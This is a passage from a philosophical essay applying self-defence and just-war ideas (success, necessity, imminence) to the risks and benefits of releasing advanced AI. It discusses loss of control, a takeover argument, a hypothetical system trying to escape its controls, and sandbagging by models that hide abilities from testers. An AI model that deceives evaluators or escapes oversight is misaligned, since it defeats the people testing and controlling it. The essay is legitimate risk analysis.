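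The case for patients is much stronger, because they stand to lose their lives, as the victims of a catastrophe would. Hurka's restriction on economic benefits doesn't apply to a woman who dies because a cure came too late, and she can't make up the loss, whereas a company might recover from a bad year. Someone with terminal cancer can't wait ten years for a safer system and still benefit from it, as a healthy 20-year-old can.

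Many of these patients are old, but the better we expect AI to be, the more they stand to lose from its delay. McMahan suggests that killing a woman of 95 who will die within a few months does her much less harm than killing a man of 20. Yet if AI were about to cure ageing, she might lose centuries by dying just before the cure arrived.

Another reply is that people over 70 have already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which AI might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

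The poor have a further claim. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in the years people have left is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but it remains. Bostrom gives two reasons to help people who are badly off, and both apply here. They may gain more from a given benefit, and they may have a stronger claim to it even if they would gain no more than others.

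The strongest case for speed is that delay would most harm people who are already badly off, can't wait, and haven't agreed to give up their chance of a cure. This is a serious reason to accept some extra risk, but it depends on cures reaching the people who need them. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but sets that question aside. If the poor got the new medicines decades after the rich, they would bear the risk of an early launch immediately and might die before they benefited.

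The case also leaves out future generations. In a discussion of his paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue for considering only existing people as his overall view, though it might form part of a better one. He notes that a grandmother, whom he would otherwise expect to favour speed, might prefer a later launch for her grandchild's sake. But young people love their parents and grandparents too, and he thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out.

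Even at its strongest, the argument from patients justifies only the risks that come from saving time. If a precaution would cost a developer a billion dollars but delay no cure, patients have every reason to want the developer to take it.

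## Must a risky defence have a reasonable chance of working?

Delaying AI leads to patients' deaths only if AI would have saved them. Defenders face a similar problem when their defence would certainly do harm but is unlikely to protect anyone. Just war theory addresses this with the *success condition*, which forbids even a defensive war if it has no reasonable prospect of success.

Political Theology Network's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War* traces the condition that a war have a reasonable chance of success to the theologians Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez, and says its purpose was to stop a just war from turning into a futile, vengeful one. The US Catholic bishops later wrote that it exists to prevent "irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance". Lang's *Against the Odds* (2024) takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low" rather than any exact probability, and notes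 that international law has no such condition. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack, whatever its chances.

Individual self-defence has a parallel condition. As Øverland (2011) states it in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, the right to self-defence can justify an otherwise impermissible act only if the act is likely to prevent the threat. Uniacke's condition is weaker and doesn't require good odds. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes her view that a person can't justify force as self-defence if he doesn't believe it can fend off the threat "to some extent".

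### The victim who cannot win

In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Daniel Statman (2008), a gang has surrounded Wayne's shelter and means to kill him, and nobody is coming to help. With his last bullets he could kill one or two of the gang, but he would almost certainly still die. If defensive harm must be likely to work, Wayne must let them kill him. Statman thinks a theory with this result refutes itself.

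His real example is the Warsaw ghetto uprising of April 1943, when Jews took up arms rather than let the Germans deport them to the Treblinka death camp. They knew they would almost certainly die, so the condition seems to imply that they had no right to kill the soldiers who came for them. Lang adds that the condition appears to favour bullies, since it makes resisting a stronger aggressor harder to justify.

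Statman's solution is that resistance can defend the victim's honour. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) quotes him arguing that victims need concrete acts of resistance to show the aggressor, themselves and others that they are not mere objects. Wayne can't save his life, but he can reaffirm his honour by fighting. On this view, determined resistance always succeeds, because the act of resisting reaffirms the victim's honour.

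Hereth replies that if victims can keep their honour without violence, then violence isn't necessary to protect it. If they can't, then a rape victim who doesn't fight back has lost her honour, which is false and cruel. Statman could answer that resistance may affirm something that its absence doesn't take away, just as speaking at a funeral honours the dead, though staying silent doesn't dishonour them. But this doesn't answer the earlier objection that affirming one's honour need not injure anyone. Statman says that Gandhi, the obvious counterexample, had overcome his concern for honour and so could not be humiliated. Most victims haven't overcome theirs, which explains why they might need to do something, but not why it must be violent.

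Øverland doubts that firing a few futile shots saves anyone's honour, which he thinks depends on the victim's attitude to what he faces. In his view, Wayne may fight because the gang's guilt weakens their claim to protection. We can test this with the invented weights used earlier, on which a defender's life counts for 100 and his attacker's for 30. If shooting gives Wayne one chance in a thousand, it averts 0.1 units of expected harm, so he may kill one man only if that man's life counts for no more than a thousandth of his own. But it seemed earlier that a defender with a gentler option may not kill a would-be murderer merely to raise his own chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9. That is right only if the attacker's life counts for more than about a twentieth of the defender's. No single weight fits both verdicts for equally guilty attackers, so guilt alone probably doesn't explain why Wayne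 may fight.

Other philosophers drop the claim that Wayne is defending himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Edmund Flanigan, who regards futile resistance as a protest against the wrong, and William Bell, who appeals to what the aggressors deserve. McMahan allows for such explanations, but he stipulates that they don't apply in his case of the useless electric shock. He suspects that people who still feel that the victim may send the shock haven't managed to set these explanations aside.

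McMahan adds that useless harm can't be proportionate in the usual way, because there is no benefit to weigh it against. One could weigh it against the wrong the attacker is committing instead, but that is how we judge whether a punishment is deserved.

### Does necessity already cover it?

If we weight benefits by their probability, a separate success condition adds little. On the same invented weights, killing an attacker inflicts 30 units of harm, so it is proportionate only if it has at least a 0.3 chance of saving the defender. If the defender has only pepper spray, which inflicts 1 unit, a 0.01 chance is enough. If his only weapon would certainly kill a bystander as well as the attacker, using it to save one life is disproportionate even if it is certain to work.

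A fixed minimum chance of success would wrongly forbid the pepper spray if it had a one-in-fifty chance of working, although the spray does little harm and might save a life. It would also wrongly permit throwing a grenade that was likely to work, even with other people nearby, unless some other condition ruled it out. *Necessity and Liability* suggests in a footnote that a defence can be necessary even when its chance of working is too low to meet a separate effectiveness condition. If so, the effectiveness condition forbids some harm that comparing the options would allow, and it needs its own justification.

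Lang's defence of the success condition explains well why the odds matter in war, but it doesn't show that a separate condition is needed. A state orders its soldiers to fight, and their lives are worth as much as anyone else's. Civilians die too, and an unscrupulous invader may target them. These are good reasons not to fight a hopeless war, but a full comparison would include all these harms anyway. They also answer the complaint that the condition makes morality favour bullies. A kidnapper who surrounds himself with hostages makes it harder to justify attacking him, but nobody concludes that morality favours him.

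The comparison doesn't remove Statman's puzzle. A defence with no chance of protecting anyone averts nothing, so any harm it does is disproportionate and unnecessary. Wayne's permission still depends on whether honour, protest or desert counts as a benefit.

### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this a practical question. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars*, treats Ukraine's resistance as a challenge to the condition. Neilsen recalls that most analysts expected a swift Russian takeover and that experts forecast Kyiv would fall within a week. Two days into the invasion, world leaders were urging President Zelenskyy to leave.

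The forecasts were wrong, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Ukraine had to decide before anyone knew that. In *What would a just exit to war in Ukraine look like* (The Irish Times, 2022), the political theorist Christopher Finlay asks whether, if the forecasts had been right, we would accept that small, poorly armed states ought to "roll over" whenever a much stronger neighbour invades. He thinks Ukrainians were justified in fighting on, and worries that the usual theory of proportionality can't explain why.

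This may be partly because a losing war can still do some good. A contributor to Daily Nous' *Philosophers On The Russian Attack On Ukraine* argues that even failed resistance inflicts losses on the aggressor, which makes it less likely to attack other countries. Hurka would count this benefit, since Ukraine already had a just cause. It is also a physical benefit to people, so it doesn't depend on a theory of honour.

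Fighting is also reasonable at lower odds when the consequences of surrender are worse or less predictable. Lang considers an invader who promises not to hurt anyone if the victims give in. He compares this to a stranger who says he is moving into your house and will kill you only if you resist. Someone who makes such a threat has shown that he doesn't care about your interests, so you have little reason to trust his promise, and resisting may be harder once you have given in.

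Lang finds no barrier in principle to Ukraine's resistance, but he doesn't think a just cause permits any loss of life, however great. He thinks leaders shouldn't make decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless they suspect that enslavement or mass killing would follow anyway. He adds that popular support may matter if citizens know the odds.

### How likely, and how complete

A defence can partly succeed, as when a country keeps its government but loses a province. So we need McMahan's distinction between how likely a defence is to avert a harm and how much of that harm it would avert. In many cases we may treat two defences alike if they avert the same amount of harm on average.

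In other cases the difference is enormous. Suppose a pandemic will kill all eight billion people unless we act. One plan is certain to protect a tenth of them. Another has a 10 per cent chance of protecting everyone, but otherwise protects nobody. Each saves 800 million lives on average, but the first guarantees that humanity survives and the second will probably end in extinction. Anyone who cares about future generations should choose the first.

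This matters for AI because its supporters often hope it will remove a danger altogether, whereas most other precautions only reduce one. A small chance of a complete solution may look better than a sure but partial one if we ask only which could solve the problem. We have to compare the whole range of results each might produce.

### A chain of conditions

For general AI to protect us from some other danger, at least three things must go right. Its developers must be able to control it. Someone must then use it against that danger, rather than only for whatever is most profitable. And that use must succeed, which may depend on people as well as on the AI. For example, if an AI designed a cheap new source of energy, people would still have to build the power stations before it could help the climate.

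Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that the system can be controlled is 0.7. If it can, the chance that someone uses it against the danger is 0.8, and if they do, the chance that it works is 0.5. The chance of the benefit is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28. The whole chain will probably fail, even though each step has at least an even chance of succeeding.

What happens when it fails depends on where it breaks. The table assumes that losing control means that everyone dies.

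| Outcome | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers lose control | 0.30 | Catastrophe |
| Controlled, but not used against the danger | 0.14 | The danger remains |
| Used against the danger, but does not work | 0.28 | The danger remains |
| Used, and works | 0.28 | The danger is gone |

A defender who shoots and misses is usually in about the same position as before. The outcomes in the two middle rows are similar, except that they waste time and money. Losing control of the AI is different because it destroys the benefit and causes the harm at the same time.

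Suppose the other danger has a 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. If we do nothing, we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If we build the AI, our chance of surviving is 0.28 plus 80 per cent of the 0.42 in the middle rows, or about 62 per cent. Building it would be disproportionate even if the only alternative were doing nothing. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of controlling the AI would have to exceed about 91 per cent before building it improved our odds.

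On the same numbers, the chance of control matters most. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 would improve humanity's chance of survival by almost nine percentage points, while raising the chance that the system works from 0.5 to 0.6 would improve it by about one.

Advanced AI can save us only if we keep control of it, so we can't estimate the danger and the benefit separately and then compare them. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 30 per cent can put the chance that AI will save us at no more than 70 per cent. If Hassabis is right that researchers don't yet know enough to put a number on the risk of losing control, then nobody can put a precise number on the chance of the benefit either.

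If the chance of losing control is only 2 per cent, this correction removes just a fiftieth of the benefit. But the steps may also be linked because a system powerful enough to end pandemics or prevent wars may be harder to control than one that can't. If so, we can't combine a modest system's chance of being controlled with a powerful system's chance of success. Both figures, and the disputed estimates of AI risk they might come from, have to describe the same system.

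### Gambling with other people's lives

The honour reply can't support the claim that humanity should go down fighting even when the odds are poor. It explains why Wayne may shoot the men who are trying to kill him: they are treating him as an object. If a bus full of passengers were parked behind them, his honour would give him no reason to shoot through it, because the passengers have not degraded him or lost any of their rights. Appeals to desert and protest also fail, since bystanders deserve no punishment and have done nothing to protest against. Øverland similarly says that success matters more in war than in private self-defence because war usually kills innocent people.

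The reply is weaker still when the threat is an asteroid or a virus, which has no contempt for anyone. A person who finds it more dignified to gamble than to wait may risk her own life, as a dying patient may choose a desperate operation, but her dignity doesn't entitle her to risk the lives of people who would rather wait.

A defence that is unlikely to work is easier to justify when everyone it puts at risk would die anyway. The fighters in the Warsaw ghetto had almost nothing left to lose, so even a slight hope could outweigh the danger to themselves. The AI in the example could also improve humanity's chance of survival, but only if the other danger were more than about 52 per cent likely to kill everyone. If that danger were only 20 per cent likely to do so, the people whose lives the developers would be risking would probably survive without the AI.

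## Is necessity judged by the facts or by the evidence?

The chance of controlling the AI affected those sums most, and nobody knows what that chance is. Defenders often face similar uncertainty, because they have to act before they know how dangerous an attacker is or what else would stop her. On the *fact-relative* standard, harm is necessary if it is the best option, whatever the defender believes. On the *evidence-relative* standard, it is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge it the best option.

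*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* uses three cases to distinguish the two standards. In the first, a man shoots his attacker dead, unaware that a button hidden under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. In the second, he shoots her in the leg to avoid killing her, but the bullet severs an artery and she dies, whereas a bullet to the head would have lodged safely in her skull. The third is the grenade that was very likely to hurt a bystander but happened not to.

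| Case | Judged by the facts | Judged by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden button | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Shot in the leg | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Lucky grenade | Necessary | Unnecessary |

Judging by the evidence gives the more natural verdict each time. But the facts still matter to someone deciding what to do. If a colleague knows about the button, she should tell the man to press it, not that he may shoot given what he knows. He wants to know what will actually do the least harm, and he relies on his evidence because he has nothing better.

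### The case for judging by the facts

Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) argues that you may kill an attacker because he will in fact violate your right not to be killed if you don't. Whether you are at fault is a separate question. In one of her cases, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may give it to her, because she needs it to live, although he would be gravely at fault. She uses the case to show that intentions don't affect permissibility, but Alfred is also mistaken about the facts, and his mistake doesn't make it wrong to give his wife the cure.

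Montague, in *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings*, applies a similar view to drone strikes on terrorists. He holds that a defensive killing is permissible only if it is in fact the only way to prevent an innocent person's death. If an attack looks likely to succeed but will actually fail, the victim may not kill the attacker. Her reasonable beliefs affect only whether we should blame her.

Thomson's account covers attackers who will certainly kill, but leaves open what to say about those who will only probably kill. This is a large gap, because we can rarely be certain about a threat. A fact-relative theorist could say that an asteroid either will or won't hit the Earth, and that this settles whether we need to deflect it, but on that view nobody could tell in advance whether a defence was necessary.

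### Two objections to the fact-relative standard

Christopher (1994), in *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*, argues against the legal theorists George Fletcher and Paul Robinson that fact-relative theories in criminal law contradict themselves. In an example of Fletcher's, Dan reasonably but wrongly believes that Allan is attacking him, so he attacks Allan, who fights back. On Fletcher's view, only Allan is justified, and Dan has at most an excuse. Fletcher thinks this is better than saying that both are justified, which would allow a passer-by to join in on either side. Christopher replies that, in an altered version of the example, Fletcher's theory implies that each man is both justified and not justified.

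We can get this result by supposing that Dan and Allan make the same mistake about each other at the same moment. Neither was under attack, so neither is justified in attacking. But then each faces an unjustified attack and is justified in fighting back, which means neither attack is unjustified. Thomson's account has a related problem. If each man will kill the other unless he is killed first, each lacks a right to life only if the other has one. So exactly one of them must have the right, although nothing about their situations could determine which.

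This is a good objection to the view that who is in the right depends on the facts alone. It bears less on necessity, because someone could use the evidence to judge whether a threat is just and the facts to judge what means of stopping it are available.

Lazar's own objection is that if necessity depended on the facts, lethal defence would almost never be permissible, in private life or in war, though it might be excusable. A defender who can shoot an attacker dead could almost always disable her instead by shooting her in exactly the right place at exactly the right angle. Lazar calls this a very short route to pacifism. The evidence-relative standard avoids this conclusion because a defender may know that some shot would almost certainly disable his attacker without killing her, but not know which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about skill. A perfect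 karate chop might knock out an attacker harmlessly, but a victim who doesn't know karate doesn't have that option.

Lazar considers a compromise that measures the objective risk of each option. It gives the right answer about the leg and the grenade, since grenades are generally riskier than rifle shots. But it fails in the button case, because pressing the button really was the least risky option. The risk also depends on how we describe the act, since throwing a grenade is usually dangerous, but throwing that grenade in that way, with the attacker standing exactly there, was not.

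The facts may be the right standard for some questions and the evidence for others. In one of McMahan's cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she aims a shotgun at him. Her evidence may make it reasonable to shoot. But on McMahan's view she is responsible for a threat that is in fact unjust, so the twin may kill her to save himself. Evidence can therefore determine what someone may do without determining who is liable if she is wrong.

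### How doubt makes the test stricter

The homeowner is mainly mistaken about whether there is a threat at all. Lazar's argument about soldiers also applies to this kind of doubt, so the less sure a defender is that he faces an unjust threat, the stricter the necessity condition becomes.

With the invented weights from the earlier example, a small doubt is enough for this to happen. When the defender was certain about his attacker, shooting her instead of disarming her inflicted 29 more units of harm and averted 40 more, so it was necessary. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that she is harmless. If she is, shooting her averts nothing, and her death counts like a bystander's, at 500 units instead of 30. Shooting her then inflicts about 52 more units of expected harm than disarming her and averts only 38 more, so it is not necessary. Shooting stops being necessary once the chance that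 she is harmless exceeds about 2 per cent. Disarming her remains better than doing nothing until that chance reaches about 75 per cent.

Doubt makes the test stricter here because killing a harmless person is much worse than failing to stop a real attacker. But doubt doesn't always count against acting. Doubt that a pandemic is coming gives us less reason to accept a dangerous defence against it, while doubt that the defence is dangerous gives us less reason to reject it. Anyone who argues for caution about AI because so much is uncertain has to say which uncertainty matters and why a mistake in one direction would be worse.

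One reason is that it is generally harder to justify killing people than failing to save them. The other reason, in the case of AI, is that a catastrophe would leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas developers who wait unnecessarily can usually change their minds.

### When informed people disagree

Lazar's test depends on what a reasonable person would judge on the available evidence. He leaves open what makes a judgment reasonable and when evidence counts as available. These gaps matter little when a gunman is at the door, because most sensible people would judge the danger similarly, but they disagree about AI.

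Häggström wrote in August 2025 that there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. He still put the risk that AI would wipe out humanity well into double-digit percentages. Aaronson got his 2 per cent by averaging 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which differ by a factor of 500.

Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates are of different things. Aaronson later narrowed the outcome that his 2 per cent described, whereas Häggström's estimate covers any way AI might wipe us out. Neither gives a date. Before comparing such figures, we need to know which outcome and period they cover, and whether they assume that developers will take better precautions.

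The rest of the disagreement may come from fairly ordinary differences that multiply. Häggström bases his case on three claims:

- It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
- People could build it in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless developers make sure that its goals match human values, it may pursue very different goals at our expense.

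Suppose a catastrophe requires the first two claims to be true and developers to fail to prevent the third. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones, gets a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe, while 10 per cent for each step gives 0.1 per cent. These results are close to the two ends of Aaronson's range.

If only one estimate fits the evidence, that doesn't help a developer who can't tell which one it is. If the evidence is so thin that many estimates are reasonable, a developer could choose the most convenient one, and a launch could be necessary by the developer's estimate but unnecessary by its critics'. It seems better to treat the disagreement as part of the evidence. A developer who knows that informed people put the risk at 10 per cent or more can't reasonably act as if it were certainly 0.1 per cent.

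### Averages, worst cases and the burden of proof

Averaging the estimates is the most obvious way to take account of disagreement, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. The geometric mean of Aaronson's two figures is about 2 per cent, while their arithmetic mean is about 25 per cent.

In the earlier example, each year of research cut AI's risk by a tenth, and other dangers had a 0.2 per cent chance of wiping us out each year. On those assumptions, we should wait about 2 years if AI's initial risk is 2.2 per cent, and about 25 years if it is 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, building AI immediately would be worse than doing nothing about the other dangers.

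If we think the two figures are equally likely to be right, we should use their arithmetic mean to calculate expected deaths, but we may have no reason to think they are equally likely. An average also depends on whom we ask, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers. Estimates from people who have all read the same argument aren't independent evidence.

A more cautious approach is to give extra weight to the worst credible estimate, or even to act as if it were true. This makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible. However, we would have to treat the dangers that AI might avert in the same way. If the worst credible estimates are 50 per cent for the risk from AI and 60 per cent for the risk from wars and pandemics, building an AI that would end them could be the safer choice. Someone who applies the rule only to AI has assumed much of the conclusion. We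 would also have to decide which estimates are credible, which is largely what people disagree about.

Häggström instead puts the burden of proof on AI developers, who he thinks should show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Montague similarly starts from a moral presumption against killing, which the circumstances may defeat. A developer that bears the burden of proof can't go ahead just because nobody has shown that its system is dangerous. The defender facing a gunman couldn't meet that burden in the few seconds he has, but a company that spends years planning a system has time to look for evidence and usually has more of it than its critics.

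The difficulty is how much proof to require. Häggström accepts that we can't reduce risk to zero, and says that a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> would hardly be worth worrying about. He doesn't give the highest risk he would accept, but says it is well below his estimate of the current risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that such calculations should be decisive when probabilities are this small. A demand for proof that no evidence could satisfy would amount to a ban, and patients who might have benefited would be worse off.

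The burden of proof is still the best of the three approaches for deciding who must produce evidence, because the developer is the one who proposes to endanger other people. But it doesn't tell us what to conclude from the evidence. For that we need a probability, and the arithmetic average is probably a better starting point than either extreme.

### Whose evidence counts?

People have different evidence, so an act can be necessary given what one person knows and unnecessary given what another knows. Lazar raises this problem for groups such as armies. He leaves open whether to judge a group by what its best-informed member knows, what its average member knows, or everything its members know between them.

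An AI developer can't rely on public evidence alone. Suppose a company's private tests show that its new system is trying to escape its controls, while everything published about the system is reassuring. The company can't justify a release by pointing out that the public has no reason to worry.

The company's private evidence isn't enough either, even if it is reassuring, because outsiders can't check it and the company has a financial interest in reading it favourably. The evidence may still be accurate, and the company may reasonably believe it. But if the company must demonstrate to others that the risk is small, it has to give them evidence they can examine. Independent inspectors could privately examine any results that are too dangerous to publish.

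Pooling everyone's evidence would give the best estimate, since one developer may have found a danger that another missed. But rivals may refuse to share what they know, and a developer can't act on evidence it can't get. This is a reason to judge each developer by the evidence it has and what it could reasonably find out, including by asking others. Developers are also uncertain about what their rivals will do.

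Lazar observes that an organised group is better than an improvised one at gathering information about the harm it will do. So we can expect a company or a government to investigate more than a frightened man at his desk would.

### A duty to look for the button

If necessity depends on the evidence a person has, people might gain permission to do harm by avoiding evidence. For example, a developer that suspected its system was dangerous could avoid testing it. A reasonable person wouldn't ignore an easy way of finding out, so the evidence-relative standard should count evidence that people could have obtained with reasonable effort.

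The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem about weapons. A villain is trying to kill a man who could stop him with a Taser or a gun. The man destroys the Taser, so he can now save himself only by shooting the villain dead. Destroying the Taser seems unlikely to make the shooting necessary. It also seems doubtful that the shooting would be necessary if he had deliberately left the Taser at home that morning, knowing the attack was likely. His excuse is better the more burdensome it would have been to keep the gentler option.

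Daniel Schwartz thinks the shooting may still be permissible as the lesser evil, even if it is unnecessary. Jonas Haeg thinks the man's earlier choices don't matter when he defends himself against a culpable attacker, but make defence harder to justify against someone who isn't culpable. Almost no one an AI catastrophe would kill is culpable for the threats AI is supposed to avert, so Haeg's distinction suggests that developers should be held responsible for choosing not to keep safer options open. The same reasoning extends to evidence they chose not to collect.

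We can estimate how long it is worth delaying an AI system to investigate it. Suppose, as before, that AI would prevent the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, and that all deaths count equally. If a system has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, a test certain to reveal whether it would do so saves 160 million lives on average, which justifies a delay of up to about two and a half years. If the chance is 25 per cent, the limit is about 32 years. If it is one in a million, the limit is little more than an hour. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about how long to investigate, but a quick first investigation is worth carrying out on all but the most optimistic estimates.

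Häggström gives the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, but because so much was at stake, three of them investigated. In a report dated the year after the test, they concluded that this was very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge had gone ahead with the test without being certain. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, so on the fact-relative standard there was no danger. On the evidence-relative standard, whether the decision was justified depends on how much doubt remained and on the downsides of further work. The investigators deserve credit for looking into the risk, but the good outcome doesn't show that they had investigated it thoroughly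 enough.

Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. In the report, OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources without human help, and called for more research on these risks, but OpenAI still released the model in 2023.

He also doubts that developers' tests can establish that more capable models are safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model may encounter, and users were still discovering new abilities in leading models months after their release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Test results for such a model are trustworthy only if it isn't inclined to deceive its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish.

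Testing is still useful despite this objection, but the objection limits how much a pass should reassure us. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and every safe model passes. If a dangerous model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 5 per cent. If it would pass nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. A developer that doesn't know how often dangerous models pass can't say how much a pass lowers the chance that its own model is dangerous.

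## Can force or risk be necessary before a threat is imminent?

A defender who waits will usually learn more about the danger and about what else might stop it, but he may lose his chance to act. The law of self-defence deals with this trade-off by allowing force only against an *imminent* threat, meaning a harm that is about to happen. In FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense* (2002), George Fletcher gives the example of a man who kills a loan shark. His plea of self-defence will fail if the loan shark had threatened to kill him in two weeks unless he paid, but it may succeed if the loan shark was at his house, pointing a gun at him and telling him to say his prayers. Necessity can explain the difference, because a man with two weeks can find the money, go to the police or leave town.

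The classic rule for states comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, which British forces destroyed in 1837. Britain claimed self-defence, and the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that it had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still disagree about whether the United Nations Charter allows a state to strike first even when it meets this test, as Ferzan explains in *Defending Imminence* (2004). Article 51 protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers think this forbids any first strike. Others think the Charter left the older right intact, limited by Webster's test.

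### Preemption and prevention

*Preemption* is action against an attack that is about to begin, and *prevention* is action against one that may come later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example of preemption. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed troops on the border. Most states did not condemn Israel. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing. Some members thought only an actual attack could justify force. Many others seemed to accept preemption in principle, but saw too little evidence that Iraq was about to attack.

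In 2002, President George W. Bush's government announced that the United States would strike first at terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The government said it was adapting the idea of an imminent threat. Ferzan replies that this policy abandons the idea, because an enemy with such weapons might attack at once, in several months or never. She also separates whether Iraq had the weapons from whether having them would have justified the 2003 invasion. The invaders found none, which answers only the first question.

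Michael Walzer rejects preventive war because it responds to fear of a neighbour's growing power rather than to anything the neighbour has done. David Luban objects that permitting it would make war too ordinary, because states constantly develop weapons, form alliances and move troops, and all of these would become grounds for war. Any state could also use the rule. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a lawyer whom Ferzan quotes, points out that it would give Pakistan a legal justification for attacking India, and North Korea one for attacking South Korea.

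These are good reasons against a general permission, but they don't show that prevention is always wrong. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 that a state should have to put its case for preventive force to the Security Council beforehand and answer to an impartial body afterwards. McMahan thinks that a person who has culpably formed the intention to attack is already liable, so a defender need not always wait for him to act on it.

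### Is imminence only evidence of necessity?

The hardest cases for the imminence rule involve women who kill abusive partners. Judy Norman's husband beat her for years, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her. She tried to leave several times, but he always found her, took her home and beat her. The day before she killed him, the police came to the house, but she was too afraid of him to make a complaint. She shot him while he slept. A North Carolina court convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and in 1989 the state's supreme court held that she was not entitled to have the jury consider self-defence, because the threat was not imminent.

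Such killings are less common than people tend to think. Holly Maguigan surveyed cases of battered women who claimed self-defence and found that 75 per cent involved a confrontation and only 8 per cent involved a sleeping man. But if Norman really couldn't escape, get help or win a fight, the rule required her to wait until she could no longer defend herself.

Paul Robinson makes the same point with a hypothetical case. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks the captive doesn't have to wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife, because the test is whether the captive needs to act now, even if the harm is days away. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, likewise argues that the law should drop the imminence requirement, because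 that requirement can forbid the only force that would save the defender.

On this view, imminence is good evidence of necessity but not a separate condition. A distant threat gives the defender time to find other options, and it may never materialise. Joshua Dressler defends the imminence rule by arguing that people are harder to predict than tornadoes because they can change their minds. As Ferzan observes, this is also an argument about necessity, since nobody needs to kill a man who would have changed his mind about attacking. The argument supports a strong presumption against acting early, but not an absolute ban.

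Dropping the rule leaves open exactly when the captive may act. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, requires force to be "immediately necessary", which Robinson fears would make the captive wait until his last morning. Lazar's comparison is more flexible. Suppose each day's delay brings a 10 per cent chance that the police will arrive and a 2 per cent chance that the kidnapper will kill the captive early. If the captive's life again counts for 100 and the kidnapper's for 30, waiting a day spares the kidnapper 3.6 units of expected harm and exposes the captive to 2, so the captive should wait. If the chance of rescue is only 1 per cent, waiting spares the kidnapper only 0.9 units, and the captive may act today.

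### Is a future attacker liable?

Ferzan thinks necessity alone can't justify defensive force, because a defender may need to act before the other person has done anything wrong. Katz gives an example in *The Solid Core in Some Suspect Approaches to Targeted Killings*. A wife knows her husband is about to learn of her infidelity and has excellent reason to think he will then kill her. He has not yet formed any intention to do so. If she may kill him now because her prediction is reliable, it is hard to see why he may not defend himself against her. But neither is mistaken about anything, so it is also hard to believe that both are in the right. Katz concludes that she is probably the one in the wrong, because she faces no imminent threat.

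In Katz's other example, a would-be terrorist has talked tentatively about attacking us. He has no concrete plan and isn't fully resolved, but we can predict with great confidence that he will attack, and that by then it will be too late to stop him. Katz reports a general intuition that we may not kill him. The man is still morally innocent, so we would be killing one innocent person to save a somewhat larger number. For most people the objection remains even when we assume the prediction is reliable, so it can't rest only on doubts about reliability.

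Katz traces the intuition to the law of attempted crimes, which doesn't punish people for intending a crime and taking a few early steps towards it. In a 1927 New York case, the police stopped a group of men who were looking for someone to rob. The court threw out their convictions because they hadn't yet found him, but praised the police for preventing a serious crime. We may therefore be entitled to interrupt a plan long before we may punish or kill the planners. This fits the necessity condition well, since stopping a man in the street harms him much less than shooting him.

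Ferzan argues that self-defence is a right to respond to aggression, and that imminence marks when aggression begins. She thinks Judy Norman could still be justified, because Norman was in effect a hostage, and a hostage may use deadly force to escape whether or not her captor plans to kill her. The same is true of Robinson's captive, so neither case shows that people may kill to stop an attack that hasn't begun.

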